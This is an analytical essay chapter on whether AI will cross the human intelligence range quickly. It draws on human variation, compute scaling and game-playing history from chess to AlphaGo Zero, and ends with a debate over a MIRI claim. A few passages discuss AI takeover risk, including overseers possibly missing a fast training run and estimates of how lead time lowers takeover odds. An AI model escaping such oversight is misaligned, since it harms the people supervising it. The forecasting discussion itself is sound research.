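### Tenfold differences among specialists

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Everyone in these comparisons had chosen science or mathematics, so people in general probably differ even more.

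Chess has a wider spread still. Ratings on the Elo scale run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for the world champion, and a simple formula turns a rating difference into odds, if one ignores draws:

odds that the stronger player wins = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

A difference of 2,000 points gives odds of 100,000 to 1.

AI Impacts also compares runners, whose bodies have nearly identical designs. The fastest are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. Since similar designs can perform very differently, the similarity of human brains does not by itself show that the range of human intelligence is narrow.

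It is harder to show from these examples that the range of intelligence is wide. Putnam problems are so hard that a student who scores zero may still know a lot of mathematics. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one participant wrote that the median person could not have invented general relativity, and another objected that such examples were circular. Only the very best humans have managed these tasks, so the tasks would be out of most people's reach however narrow the range was.

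AI Impacts doesn't know how common tenfold differences are, or how much they come from general mental ability rather than from learning and non-cognitive skills. It also suspects that training improves general intelligence less than it improves skill at a board game, in which case chess exaggerates the human range of intelligence.

### How harmful mutations keep people different

The same analysis explains how people with nearly identical brains could come to differ so much. Parents copy their DNA imperfectly, so every child has some mutations that neither parent had. Some of these make the brain work a little worse. Natural selection removes them, because carriers leave slightly fewer descendants, but removing a mildly harmful mutation takes many generations, and new ones arrive all the time. The population settles where removals match arrivals. In the simplest model:

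average harmful mutations per person = new harmful mutations per birth ÷ fraction by which each one reduces a carrier's number of children

Suppose each child gets one new mutation of this kind, and each mutation reduces its carrier's number of children by 1%. The average person then carries 100 of these mutations, with a standard deviation of 10, the square root of the average. If each mutation lowers a person's test score by one point, the best and worst scores among a thousand people will differ by roughly 60 points.

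This calculation, which supplies the biology behind the broken widget machines, doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. People would differ by the same 60 points whether engineers needed a week or a century to improve on the best of them. AI Impacts therefore concludes that nobody can infer much about the pace of AI from the mere fact that people vary.

Yudkowsky's critics also can't infer a slow crossing from wide human variation, since AI developers don't make progress by repairing human mutations. AI Impacts suggests looking at what causes the variation. For example, if people who spent more energy on thinking turned out to be much smarter, that would suggest that enlarging an AI would make it much smarter too.

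Brain size seems unlikely to be the main cause of differences in human intelligence. When developers enlarge a neural network, its loss falls according to a power law, so each further improvement requires multiplying the network's size or its data. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) raises the puzzle of why people differ so much in intelligence if brains scale in a similar way. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two. If loss fell with the tenth root of size (an exponent chosen for illustration), doubling a brain would cut its loss by only 7%, and people should be almost equally intelligent.

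A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *scaling laws vs individual differences* replied that intelligence depends on much more than brain volume, including the insulation around nerve fibres, the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, and the number of harmful mutations throughout the body. In the 2022 discussion of the human range, another participant argued that it is much easier to damage a brain than to improve one, so people range from zero to a peak well above the median person. An AI improving towards that peak would then spend a long time within the human range.

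### Minecraft, mice and whales

Scott Alexander thought the mutation argument explained why people differ, but not why the differences should look large beside the gap between a mouse and an average person. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he was trying to reconcile Yudkowsky's drawing, which he had found convincing, with AI Impacts' finding that programs took decades to get from mediocre to brilliant at games.

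Another of his explanations is that the brain has great computing power but people can use little of it for chess. He imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have restricted to Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations a second. Human brains may be similar. They solve hard equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. If people play chess in a similarly inefficient way, the worst players may be close to as bad as possible, and the best may have found a way to use more of the brain's power.

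His counterexample was driving, which relies on recognizing objects and moving among them. Brains evolved to do both, so if this explanation were right, people should all drive about equally well. But it seemed to him in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considered whether AI's uneven abilities merely average out at the human level, but found it surprising that the average should fall within the human range so often. A commenter on his essay had a good answer, which was that people only hold contests between humans and computers in tasks where both have a chance, and not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

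The remaining possibility is that Yudkowsky's spacing is wrong because humans are so far beyond every other animal. Alexander invents a "zoological IQ" that gives a mouse 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached 20 in its first five years and kept that pace would take another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and 37.5 more to reach Einstein. Mutations could easily produce such a range, because someone could be much less intelligent than Einstein and still be well ahead of a chimpanzee.

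As a rough check, Alexander compared brain volumes. In a sample of 46 European-American men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample exceeds them by 550 to 775. The human range is therefore a little smaller than the gap below it, but much wider relative to that gap than in Yudkowsky's drawing. Alexander called this a very weak estimate, and Einstein fits it poorly because his brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average man's.

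Alexander's best argument that the human range could be so wide is an analogy with whales. Whales evolved from a horse-like ancestor in a couple of million years, by his account. Today the difference in size between two subspecies of blue whale is greater than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. Humans may likewise be so intelligent that the differences among them are greater than the differences between much less intelligent animals.

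If the human range is this wide, AI would take a long time to cross it at a steady rate of progress. But if evolution raised intelligence that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. AI progress might then speed up. Alexander admitted that this didn't fit the AI of 2017, when making a better chess program still took a lot of work.

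### Learning ability and competence

Matthew Barnett's 2019 essay *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* offers a way to reconcile the two views. It distinguishes learning ability, or how readily someone picks up a new skill, from competence, or how well they perform it now. Magnus Carlsen, the world chess champion at the time, could have beaten Barnett while blindfolded. But Carlsen had played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett had hardly played at all. Barnett thinks the gap between Carlsen and experts who had practised as much would be much smaller.

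On this account, people differ widely in competence but little in learning ability. A mouse could never learn chess, and no human could learn chess in ninety dimensions. In one version of the theory, most people could learn whatever the best can learn. Barnett cites the educator Sal Khan, who points out that about 15% of western Europeans could read four hundred years ago. An educated person then might have guessed that 20 or 30% were capable of it, but today nearly everyone learns. The example is a fair warning against mistaking a lack of schooling for a lack of ability, though original physics is much harder than reading.

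Some people work hard at calculus and still can't learn it. Barnett puts this down to a "broken part", which may be as minor as a tendency to lose focus during lectures. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any difference in learning that remains after equal practice can be blamed on a broken part.

An AI can match a human's competence while learning much less efficiently. According to Barnett, the Go program AlphaGo needed a hundred million games to become as competent as the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. Claim C could therefore hold for competence or for learning efficiency without holding for both. A forecast of what AI will be able to do concerns competence, and even Barnett accepts that the human range of competence is wide.

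Giving people and animals the same unfamiliar task and counting their attempts is one way to test how narrow the range of learning ability is. A commenter in the 2022 discussion found a study from the 1960s that did this with the oddity problem, which involves picking the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The figures probably come from a 1968 paper by Strong, Drash and Hedges. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) mentions their work with rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees.

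These results don't support a narrow human range, because the gap between the children and the best humans was at least as large as the gap between the chimpanzees and the children. The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimpanzees, and the best humans needed 622 fewer than the children. In relative terms, the children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees, and the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children.

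Young children are a poor stand-in for the village idiot, however, because most of them will learn faster when they are older. The counts also depend heavily on procedure. In 1961 Bernstein tested apes on a version of the problem in which the two matching objects are merely more similar to each other than to the odd one. The apes needed 530 to 640 trials, fewer than the children in the other study.

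Animals of one species also differ a good deal. The four squirrel monkeys that Thomas and Frost trained needed between 520 and 1,200 trials on the first of their main tasks. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, warned that comparing species by such quantities mixes intellectual abilities with other ones. A monkey may be slow because it sees poorly or has had enough of the currants used as rewards.

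### Wechsler's factor of two or three

In 1935, David Wechsler, the psychologist who later created some of the best-known IQ tests, found a much narrower range. He compared the best person in a thousand with the worst on many human capacities, including running. For capacities with a proper unit of measurement, the best often exceeded the worst by a factor of only 2 or 3. The essayist Gwern cited this result in the 2022 discussion.

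Gwern saw no obvious reason why the factor should not be 10 or 100, and took the result as a sign that humans are all fundamentally alike. He noted that most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, with little variation. Trained memorizers can reach hundreds of digits, and computers can store trillions. But the memorizers are human too, so the range is narrow only among people who haven't practised. This fits Barnett's distinction.

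Gwern also suggested how Wechsler's small factors could produce differences as large as Shockley's. The number of papers a scientist publishes may depend on several abilities multiplied together, such as intelligence, ideas and hard work:

output = intelligence × ideas × work

If a scientist's output depends on three abilities multiplied together, and the best scientist is 2.5 times as good as the worst on each, the best will publish nearly sixteen times as much (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 15.6). If the abilities were unrelated, few people would be at the top on all three, and it would take about six such abilities to produce a tenfold difference in output between the best and worst of a thousand scientists.

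This gives defenders of the drawing a good reply to Shockley's evidence. Suppose an AI starts level with the worst scientist and doubles each of the three abilities every year. In about sixteen months, each ability will have grown by a factor of 2.5, and the AI's output will have risen almost sixteenfold. So AI could overtake everyone fairly soon even if people differ enormously in what they produce.

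Wechsler's result does not show that the human range is small compared with the gap below it, because showing that would require a chimpanzee's score on the same measure. A chimpanzee has a vocabulary close to zero but would climb better than any human. The result also covers mainly simple capacities, such as repeating digits backwards, which presumably do not explain Einstein's advantage over other physicists.

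### The range in units of compute

Some writers have tried to measure the human range by what it would cost to cross. They use effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a model, with better methods counted as if they were extra computing power. With development effort counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, the crossing time is:

crossing time in years = orders of magnitude across the human range ÷ orders of magnitude added per year

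A 2026 LessWrong post estimates how differences in IQ translate into effective compute by comparing two S-shaped curves. An AI's chance of success on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude. A person's chance of correctly answering a question on an IQ test rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The post matches the two widths and concludes that 50 IQ points correspond to about one order of magnitude of effective compute.

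Three standard deviations either side of the average covers IQs from 55 to 145. Those 90 points correspond to 1.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which the writer describes as close to two. AI will cross two orders of magnitude in 2.9 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, or in 1.7 years if it grows fifteenfold.

The fifteenfold figure comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which also gives two alternative conversion rates. One is based on exam scores. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a college entrance test, and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam, with gains on other exams in between. That suggests a gain of about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

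The other rate comes from human brains. A person whose brain is one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average has an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A brain would have to grow by 12% about twenty times to become ten times as large, which at this rate would add about six standard deviations of IQ. The gain drops to three standard deviations if developers split each increase in compute between a larger model and more data, as they usually do.

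| Conversion rate | Orders of magnitude for the range from −3 to +3 standard deviations | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, rounded | 2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 IQ points per order | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 25 IQ points per order | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Exam scores, 1 standard deviation per order | 6 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Brain size, 3 to 6 standard deviations per order | 1 to 2 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.9 to 1.7 |

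The rows for 25 and 100 points are the limits of what the LessWrong post considers likely. The table's answers run from about nine months to more than eight years, so they do little to settle how wide the range is. Redwood Research gives more weight to the exam scores than to brain size because the scores come from AI models.

The LessWrong estimate is weakly supported because its two curves describe different tests. A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard questions, so AI takes longer to master the whole set than any one question, but the 50 IQ points refer to single questions. If AI masters a single question within half an order of magnitude, the estimated human range shrinks by half. A proper comparison would give the same unpublished questions to people and to models of known effective compute, and as far as the writer could tell, nobody had done this.

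Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project comes closest to a direct measurement. On its offline questions, which models have hopefully not seen in training, the best scores rose from an IQ of about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 90 points would take four and a half to six years. The writer thinks this understates the speed, because a model with uneven abilities passes some questions early and others late. That may be right, but it means choosing the indirect measurement over the direct one.

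The post's method also assumes that effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. Like Ruthenis, the writer expects good training material to become harder to find as models improve. The human range also extends past an IQ of 145. About one person in 740 scores higher than that, and ability like Einstein's is rarer than one in 740.

An attempt to include such people comes from tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a LessWrong post whose title abbreviates "orders of magnitude". The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of up to 17%, and brain volume explains perhaps 5% of the variation in intelligence. To make neurons account for all of it, tickybob multiplies the 17% by 4.47, which gives 76%. The most intelligent of ten billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average:

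1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9

This person would have the equivalent of about six times the average number of neurons. A language model with six times as many weights needs about 36 times the compute to train well. If compute grew fifteenfold a year, AI would go from the level of an average person to that of a historic genius in about sixteen months.

tickybob calls this a toy model, and it fails at the lower end. Anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average, or about one person in eleven, would have fewer than zero neurons. A commenter suggested that the ingredients of intelligence might multiply rather than add up, which would avoid negative numbers. With the same inputs, the genius would then have about 96 times the average number of neurons, and the distance from the average person would grow from 1.5 orders of magnitude to about 4.

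All of these estimates are much longer than the month in Yudkowsky's illustration. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows by about 25% in a month, which is worth roughly five IQ points at the LessWrong post's rate. Developers would have to increase it a hundredfold to cross two orders of magnitude in that month.

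## What game-playing programs showed

Games test claim C more directly than IQ scores or brain sizes do. Chess and Go players are ranked from beginner to champion, and programmers have been trying to move their programs up these rankings since the 1950s. In every game described here, decades passed between the first program that played like a beginner and the first that matched or beat the best humans. But within a single training run, programs have gone from random moves to superhuman play in days or even hours.

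### Decades from beginner to champion

The most systematic figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages on other tasks. Each page gives the number of years between the earliest program found at beginner level and the earliest found at the top of the human range.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level | Top of the range | Crossing time |
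|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | under 19 years | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 4 years | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | 1998 | 2018, high professional level | about 21 years |
| ImageNet (labelling pictures) | over 14 years | 2012 | 2015, one trained person | 3 years |

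The early dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts relies on a graph that gives a 1957 program a beginner's rating of about 800, without a source. The end date is better supported. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851 and any rating a human has achieved since. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall. Counting from 1957 to 1997 would still give 40 years.

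Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the top of the human range. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year from 800 to 2902, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Ratings from different pools of players don't match exactly, so the small difference between the two rates means little. Yudkowsky was right, at least in chess, that progress has no special reason to stop at the human level, but programs took half a century to cross the human range.

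*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television in 1956. It is unclear how well the program played. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he didn't win that title until 1966. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before illness forced him to withdraw. That puts Chinook about level with the best human player, but not clearly above him. AI Impacts took most of this from Wikipedia, found contradictions in it and called the data somewhat unreliable.

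The StarCraft figure is weaker still. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought anyone could have written one good enough to beat a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. Komincz was a strong professional who had finished about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a sequel, so the two dates come from different games. How AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether the rules let it issue commands faster than a person can.

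Picture labelling looks like the exception. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and a contestant gets five guesses at the category of each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) bases its beginner level on a test of five people, the researchers and some friends, whose median score was 81%. The program AlexNet passed that in 2012 with 84.7%, though the best of the five had scored 89%. The upper limit is the 94.9% scored by a single annotator who had studied the categories. A program beat that in 2015 with 95.5%.

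But nobody trains for years to label ImageNet pictures, and no world champion exists. The three years therefore cover only the distance from an ordinary person to a practised one. In chess that distance is a small part of the range, so the crossing time would look much shorter if chess had no professionals. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that began with the same question from AI Impacts, reports the opposite problem, which is that developers test some programs only against experts, leaving no beginners to compare them with.

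Yudkowsky's drawing has a long stretch below the village idiot and a short one from there to Einstein. In the table, ImageNet fits these proportions, with over fourteen years below the human range and three inside it. The games show the opposite pattern, as chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play and then needed 49 years to cross the human range. This comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers give a chess program the rules, the board and a list of legal moves. A chimpanzee has none of these, so the programs skipped much of the progress that the lower part of his line represents. This problem doesn't affect the crossing times. Moving the starting date for any of the games by ten years would still leave a crossing of at least a decade.

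### Go from 1968 to 2017

People who think games support claim C usually cite Go, but its history can also be used to argue against the claim. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) begins with a program that Albert Zobrist wrote for his thesis in 1968. The program estimated how much influence each side's stones had over the surrounding territory, but how well it played is unknown.

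Go ranks start at 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu, then rise through the amateur dan grades to a separate professional scale that ends at 9 dan. Early programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no rank. Grace instead uses informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. These guesses suggest that programs played better than human beginners by 1987. The real date could well be earlier, which would mean that programs took longer to cross the human range.

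Programs then played at amateur level for decades. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations and counting how often they lead to a win, eventually brought them to advanced amateur level, but professionals still beat them easily.

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, changed this quickly. Its developers trained a neural network to predict human moves from 30 million positions in online games, then combined such networks with tree search. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, who held the second of the nine professional grades, five games to none. Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind (2016) called this "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Five months later, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, a ninth-grade professional with eighteen international titles, four games to one. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat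 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a match in Wuzhen (Tsang, 2017, *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence*).

Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was the better player, so Grace uses an indirect argument. That October, DeepMind announced a version that beat the May one in 89 games out of 100, which is odds of about 8 to 1. Under the rating formula for chess, odds multiply:

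odds of the new version against Ke Jie = 8.1 × odds of the May version against Ke Jie

The new version would therefore beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the May version could beat him in more than 11% of games. That is a safe assumption because the May version won their match 3–0, so 2017 is a reasonable end date.

Programs thus needed at least 28 years to get from beginner level to beating a professional at all, and about 19 months to get from there past the best player in the world. If claim C were only about professionals, Go would support it fairly well. The last stage may have been quick partly because, as Grace remarks, the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones, and the new method presumably explains the rest. Anyone who in 2014 had extrapolated from the decades of progress at amateur level would have been badly wrong about 2016, and a similar burst could happen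 in other fields. But claim C also covers weaker players, and a forecast that AI would pass from weak human play to the best human play within a month, or even within five years, would have failed.

### Three days of self-play

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, made Go famous in debates about takeoff. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned without any human games, through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself.

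Training starts with a neural network whose weights are random. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, both useless at first. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide a search through continuations, which usually finds a somewhat better move than the network would have picked on its own. After the game, the training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities shift towards the moves the search chose, and its estimates shift towards the actual result. The improved network guides a better search in the next game, which produces better moves to learn from.

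Self-play can pass the human level without slowing down for lack of stronger players to learn from. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games remain instructive at every stage, and the rules of Go determine who won each one. But self-play is a limited feedback loop. The program improves its weights but not its architecture or training method, so it does none of the AI research that recursive self-improvement requires.

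After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. The older version had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to none, using four of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 out of 100 games against the program that had defeated Ke Jie.

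DeepMind's researchers also tried training AlphaGo Zero on human games. It learned faster at first but ended up weaker than the version that had taught itself. This is the best experimental support for the view, which Thane Ruthenis later applied to language models, that copying people brings quick gains and then hinders progress. But the result comes from one game, whose rules determine exactly who won. A language model trained without human text would have no such test for most of what people write about.

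AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, used the same training method for three games: Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In Go, it took eight hours of training to beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In chess, it passed Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours. The full chess training run lasted nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero then won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* uses these results to argue that AI may surpass human intelligence in general soon after reaching it.

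The reported training times are accurate, but the work was spread across a great many machines. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games in three days is about 19 games a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 chips, according to a summary of *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go*, DeepMind's fuller account of the program. On a single chip, nine hours of that work would have taken about five years. The length of a training run therefore depends on how much hardware its owners are willing to pay for.

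Differences in hardware also make AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish harder to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much raw processing power as Stockfish during play. The commenter also guessed that each doubling of speed is worth 20 rating points to a program like Stockfish. At that rate, a 5,000-fold speedup, or about twelve doublings, would add 240 points, enough for Stockfish to score about 80% against its original version. AlphaZero scored 64%. The commenter acknowledged that this comparison treats quite different kinds of chip as interchangeable. The estimate suggests that a much faster Stockfish might have played as well as AlphaZero, though it casts no doubt on how quickly AlphaZero learned.

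### Yudkowsky's reading and Hanson's answer

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had thought that an AI's architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components, which many companies would have to supply. On that view, progress would be gradual and no single laboratory would get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero came from one laboratory, was simpler than its predecessors, and played better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries.

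In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers were losing interest. Researchers had achieved this by improving and simplifying the architecture, with no AI improving itself. He also concluded from this that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

This works better as an argument about Hanson's position than about the human range. The two years measure the field's progress, but they start at the bottom of the professional ranks, after programs had played at amateur level for about three decades. Yudkowsky's post did not mention the village idiot or Einstein. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system where a program can learn everything from the board, and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn the game.

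One commenter estimated that humanity has played about 5 trillion games of Go, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero, assuming 120 million people each played two games a day for sixty years. But millions of those players learned the same opening lessons separately. Others pointed out that serious players improve mainly by solving set problems and going over games together, so the number of games is a poor measure of what they learn.

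Hanson answered within days. He agreed that AI often makes fast progress on a narrow task, but doubted that one system could improve that fast across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat every human at something, such as methods for sorting lists, and none had come close to producing general AI. In his view, AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complication is the hard part. He accepted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

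An earlier LessWrong discussion of *AlphaGo* contains a similar objection, that people could have announced a breakthrough in general intelligence just as plausibly when programs first beat professionals at draughts or chess. Still, Hanson may have conceded too little. One reader of his reply complained that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, although its design had replaced several specialised parts with a single network. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind. AlphaGo looks like a fair example within Go.

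Later developments fit neither Yudkowsky's view nor Hanson's very well. Rereading Yudkowsky's post some years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noticed that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models that used a simple architecture and a lot of computing power to beat more specialised programs at many tasks. That counts against Hanson's expectation that a broadly capable AI would need many separate tools. But those models learned from humanity's accumulated writings, which AlphaGo Zero did not use, and this fits Hanson's consistent emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

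### Which clock claim C needs

The person who opened the 2022 LessWrong discussion of the human range argued that games had never supported Yudkowsky's drawing. In draughts, chess and Go, AI took years or decades to get from the level of weak human players to beyond the strongest. AlphaZero's hours of self-play did not confirm the drawing, because programs had first reached the weak human level decades before.

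This objection is right, because the crossing time starts with the first AI at the bottom of the range, regardless of who built it or how. In chess that was a program of the 1950s, so AlphaZero's results in 2017 don't shorten the crossing time. Development work counts too, and AlphaGo Zero's three days of training leave most of it out. They came after two years of work on AlphaGo and half a century of work on Go programs, during which people invented tree search and modern neural networks.

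In another LessWrong exchange, a defender of the fast view listed chess, Go, Atari video games and the board game Diplomacy as cases where AI had gone from subhuman to superhuman in years or even months. The reply was that the drawing is about proportions, and that people usually saw fairly smooth progress through the whole human range. Fast progress overall does not show that the last part was faster than the rest.

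The 2022 post allowed that the training run might still be the better guide to how systems capable of transforming the world will arrive. Suppose that no existing method can produce a general AI even at the village idiot's level, and that a laboratory then finds one that can. If a single run takes the system from random weights to beyond Einstein in a week, the same program is both the first AI at the bottom of the range and the first above its top. The crossing then takes the same time whether it is measured within the training run or between the first AIs to reach each level. Steven Byrnes expects something close to this from a future brain-like AI.

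Go did not meet the first condition, because mediocre programs had existed for thirty years when AlphaGo Zero began to train. General AI may not meet it either, since people already use language models of middling ability every day. Even if a new method crossed the human range in a week, people would already be used to roughly human-level machines and could have used the earlier years to prepare.

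The speed of a training run would still matter to the people supervising it. If they test a system once a week and it crosses the human range in three days, they may never examine a version of middling ability. But they could save copies along the way, stop the run and study a mediocre version for as long as they like, which nobody can do with the progress of a whole field. DeepMind could have kept AlphaGo Zero at amateur level for a year, though a company racing its competitors might not choose to do that.

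It is also doubtful that results in Go carry over to the wider world. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) pointed out that Go has a fixed set of moves, no hidden information, no chance and an undisputed winner. Another added that most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China cannot work out facts about it by thinking harder, and neither could an AI by playing against itself. Self-play provides the strongest evidence that a machine can cross the human range in days, but that evidence comes from tasks where the machine can generate its own experience and check its own results.

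### The dispute over MIRI's sentence

In 2025, MIRI still measured progress in Go both by calendar time across programs and by the length of a single training run. *The Problem* says that Go programs went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year, and that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human in three days. Both statements are fair, but the first covers only the top of the human range and the second only a single run, so neither gives the time it took to get from weak human play to the best.

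The disputed claim is that AI far outperforms people as soon as it can do a task at all, or "very soon afterwards". It leaves out these limits. MIRI calls this pattern so common that it hardly needs mentioning, and thinks it would be very strange if it didn't hold for science and engineering.

Ryan Greenblatt objected on LessWrong that the sentence was false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, buying things online and recognising whether a picture contains a dog. He thought that defining the task as beating one of the thousand best professionals could make it mostly true for Go, but that this was cherry-picking and Go was unusual anyway. He also asked whether "very soon afterwards" was supposed to mean within ten years.

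The text's defender replied with rough dates. By these, AI took about eight years to cross the human range in Go, counting from the tree-search programs of 2009, about forty in chess, counting from the mid-1960s, and about five in recognising dogs, counting from AlexNet in 2012. The periods for Go and chess are shorter than those of AI Impacts because the defender started counting from later dates. Even so, all three are too long to support the sentence.

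The defender also tried to save part of the claim by defining tasks more narrowly. Suppose a job requires labelling pictures with an error rate below 10%, and a skilled person's error rate is 5%. AlexNet's was 15.3%, so it couldn't do the job. A program of 2014 or 2015 could, and it was immediately faster and cheaper than any person and could run without rest. On this definition, AI goes from useless to clearly preferable in one step.

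That is a good description of how employers might experience the change, but it does little to defend the sentence. The definition counts a machine as able to do the task "at all" only when it is close to the skilled human level. Most of the human range lies below that point, so the machine has only a short distance left and will naturally cover it soon. Much of its advantage also comes from speed and price, which a program can have even if it makes more mistakes than a professional.

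The defender's proposed rewrite gives people a handful of years once AIs can compete with professionals. It starts counting from a similar point but says so explicitly. It fits Go, where Ke Jie's defeat came 19 months after Fan Hui's. It fits chess less well. If professional level begins at a rating of about 2200, as a source quoted by AI Impacts says, programs improving at their average pace would have needed about sixteen years to get from there to 2902. Chess has the longest and best-measured record of all these games, though the defender called it a "weird outlier".

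Greenblatt cared about the wording because *The Problem* argues that building superintelligence would almost certainly end in catastrophe, and he thought the argument depended on a very fast takeoff. Another critic in the thread agreed, because a few years of roughly human-level AI would make the danger more obvious to the public and let researchers use such systems for safety research. One participant thought that three years at that level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. The defender was more pessimistic about using the time well and wondered whether three years would change the conclusion. But he accepted that this was a bad place to exaggerate and that the case for a rewrite was stronger than before.

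MIRI had not made the change on its own website by July 2026, almost a year later. The LessWrong copy has the same sentence. The two versions differ in the passage about Go, where the LessWrong copy says AlphaGo Zero became "vastly more capable" than any human player and the website says only "more capable".

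## How long language models have been in the human range

Chess players have ratings, so disagreements about chess programs are mostly about which rating to count from. Nobody has rated all of humanity at the tasks language models do, such as drafting legal memos, arguing about tax or predicting elections, so working out how long the models have been in the human range requires choosing human baselines first.

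### Dating entry and exit

The method AI Impacts used for picture labelling also works for language models. It involves choosing a low and a top human baseline for each task, then finding the first model to pass each baseline.

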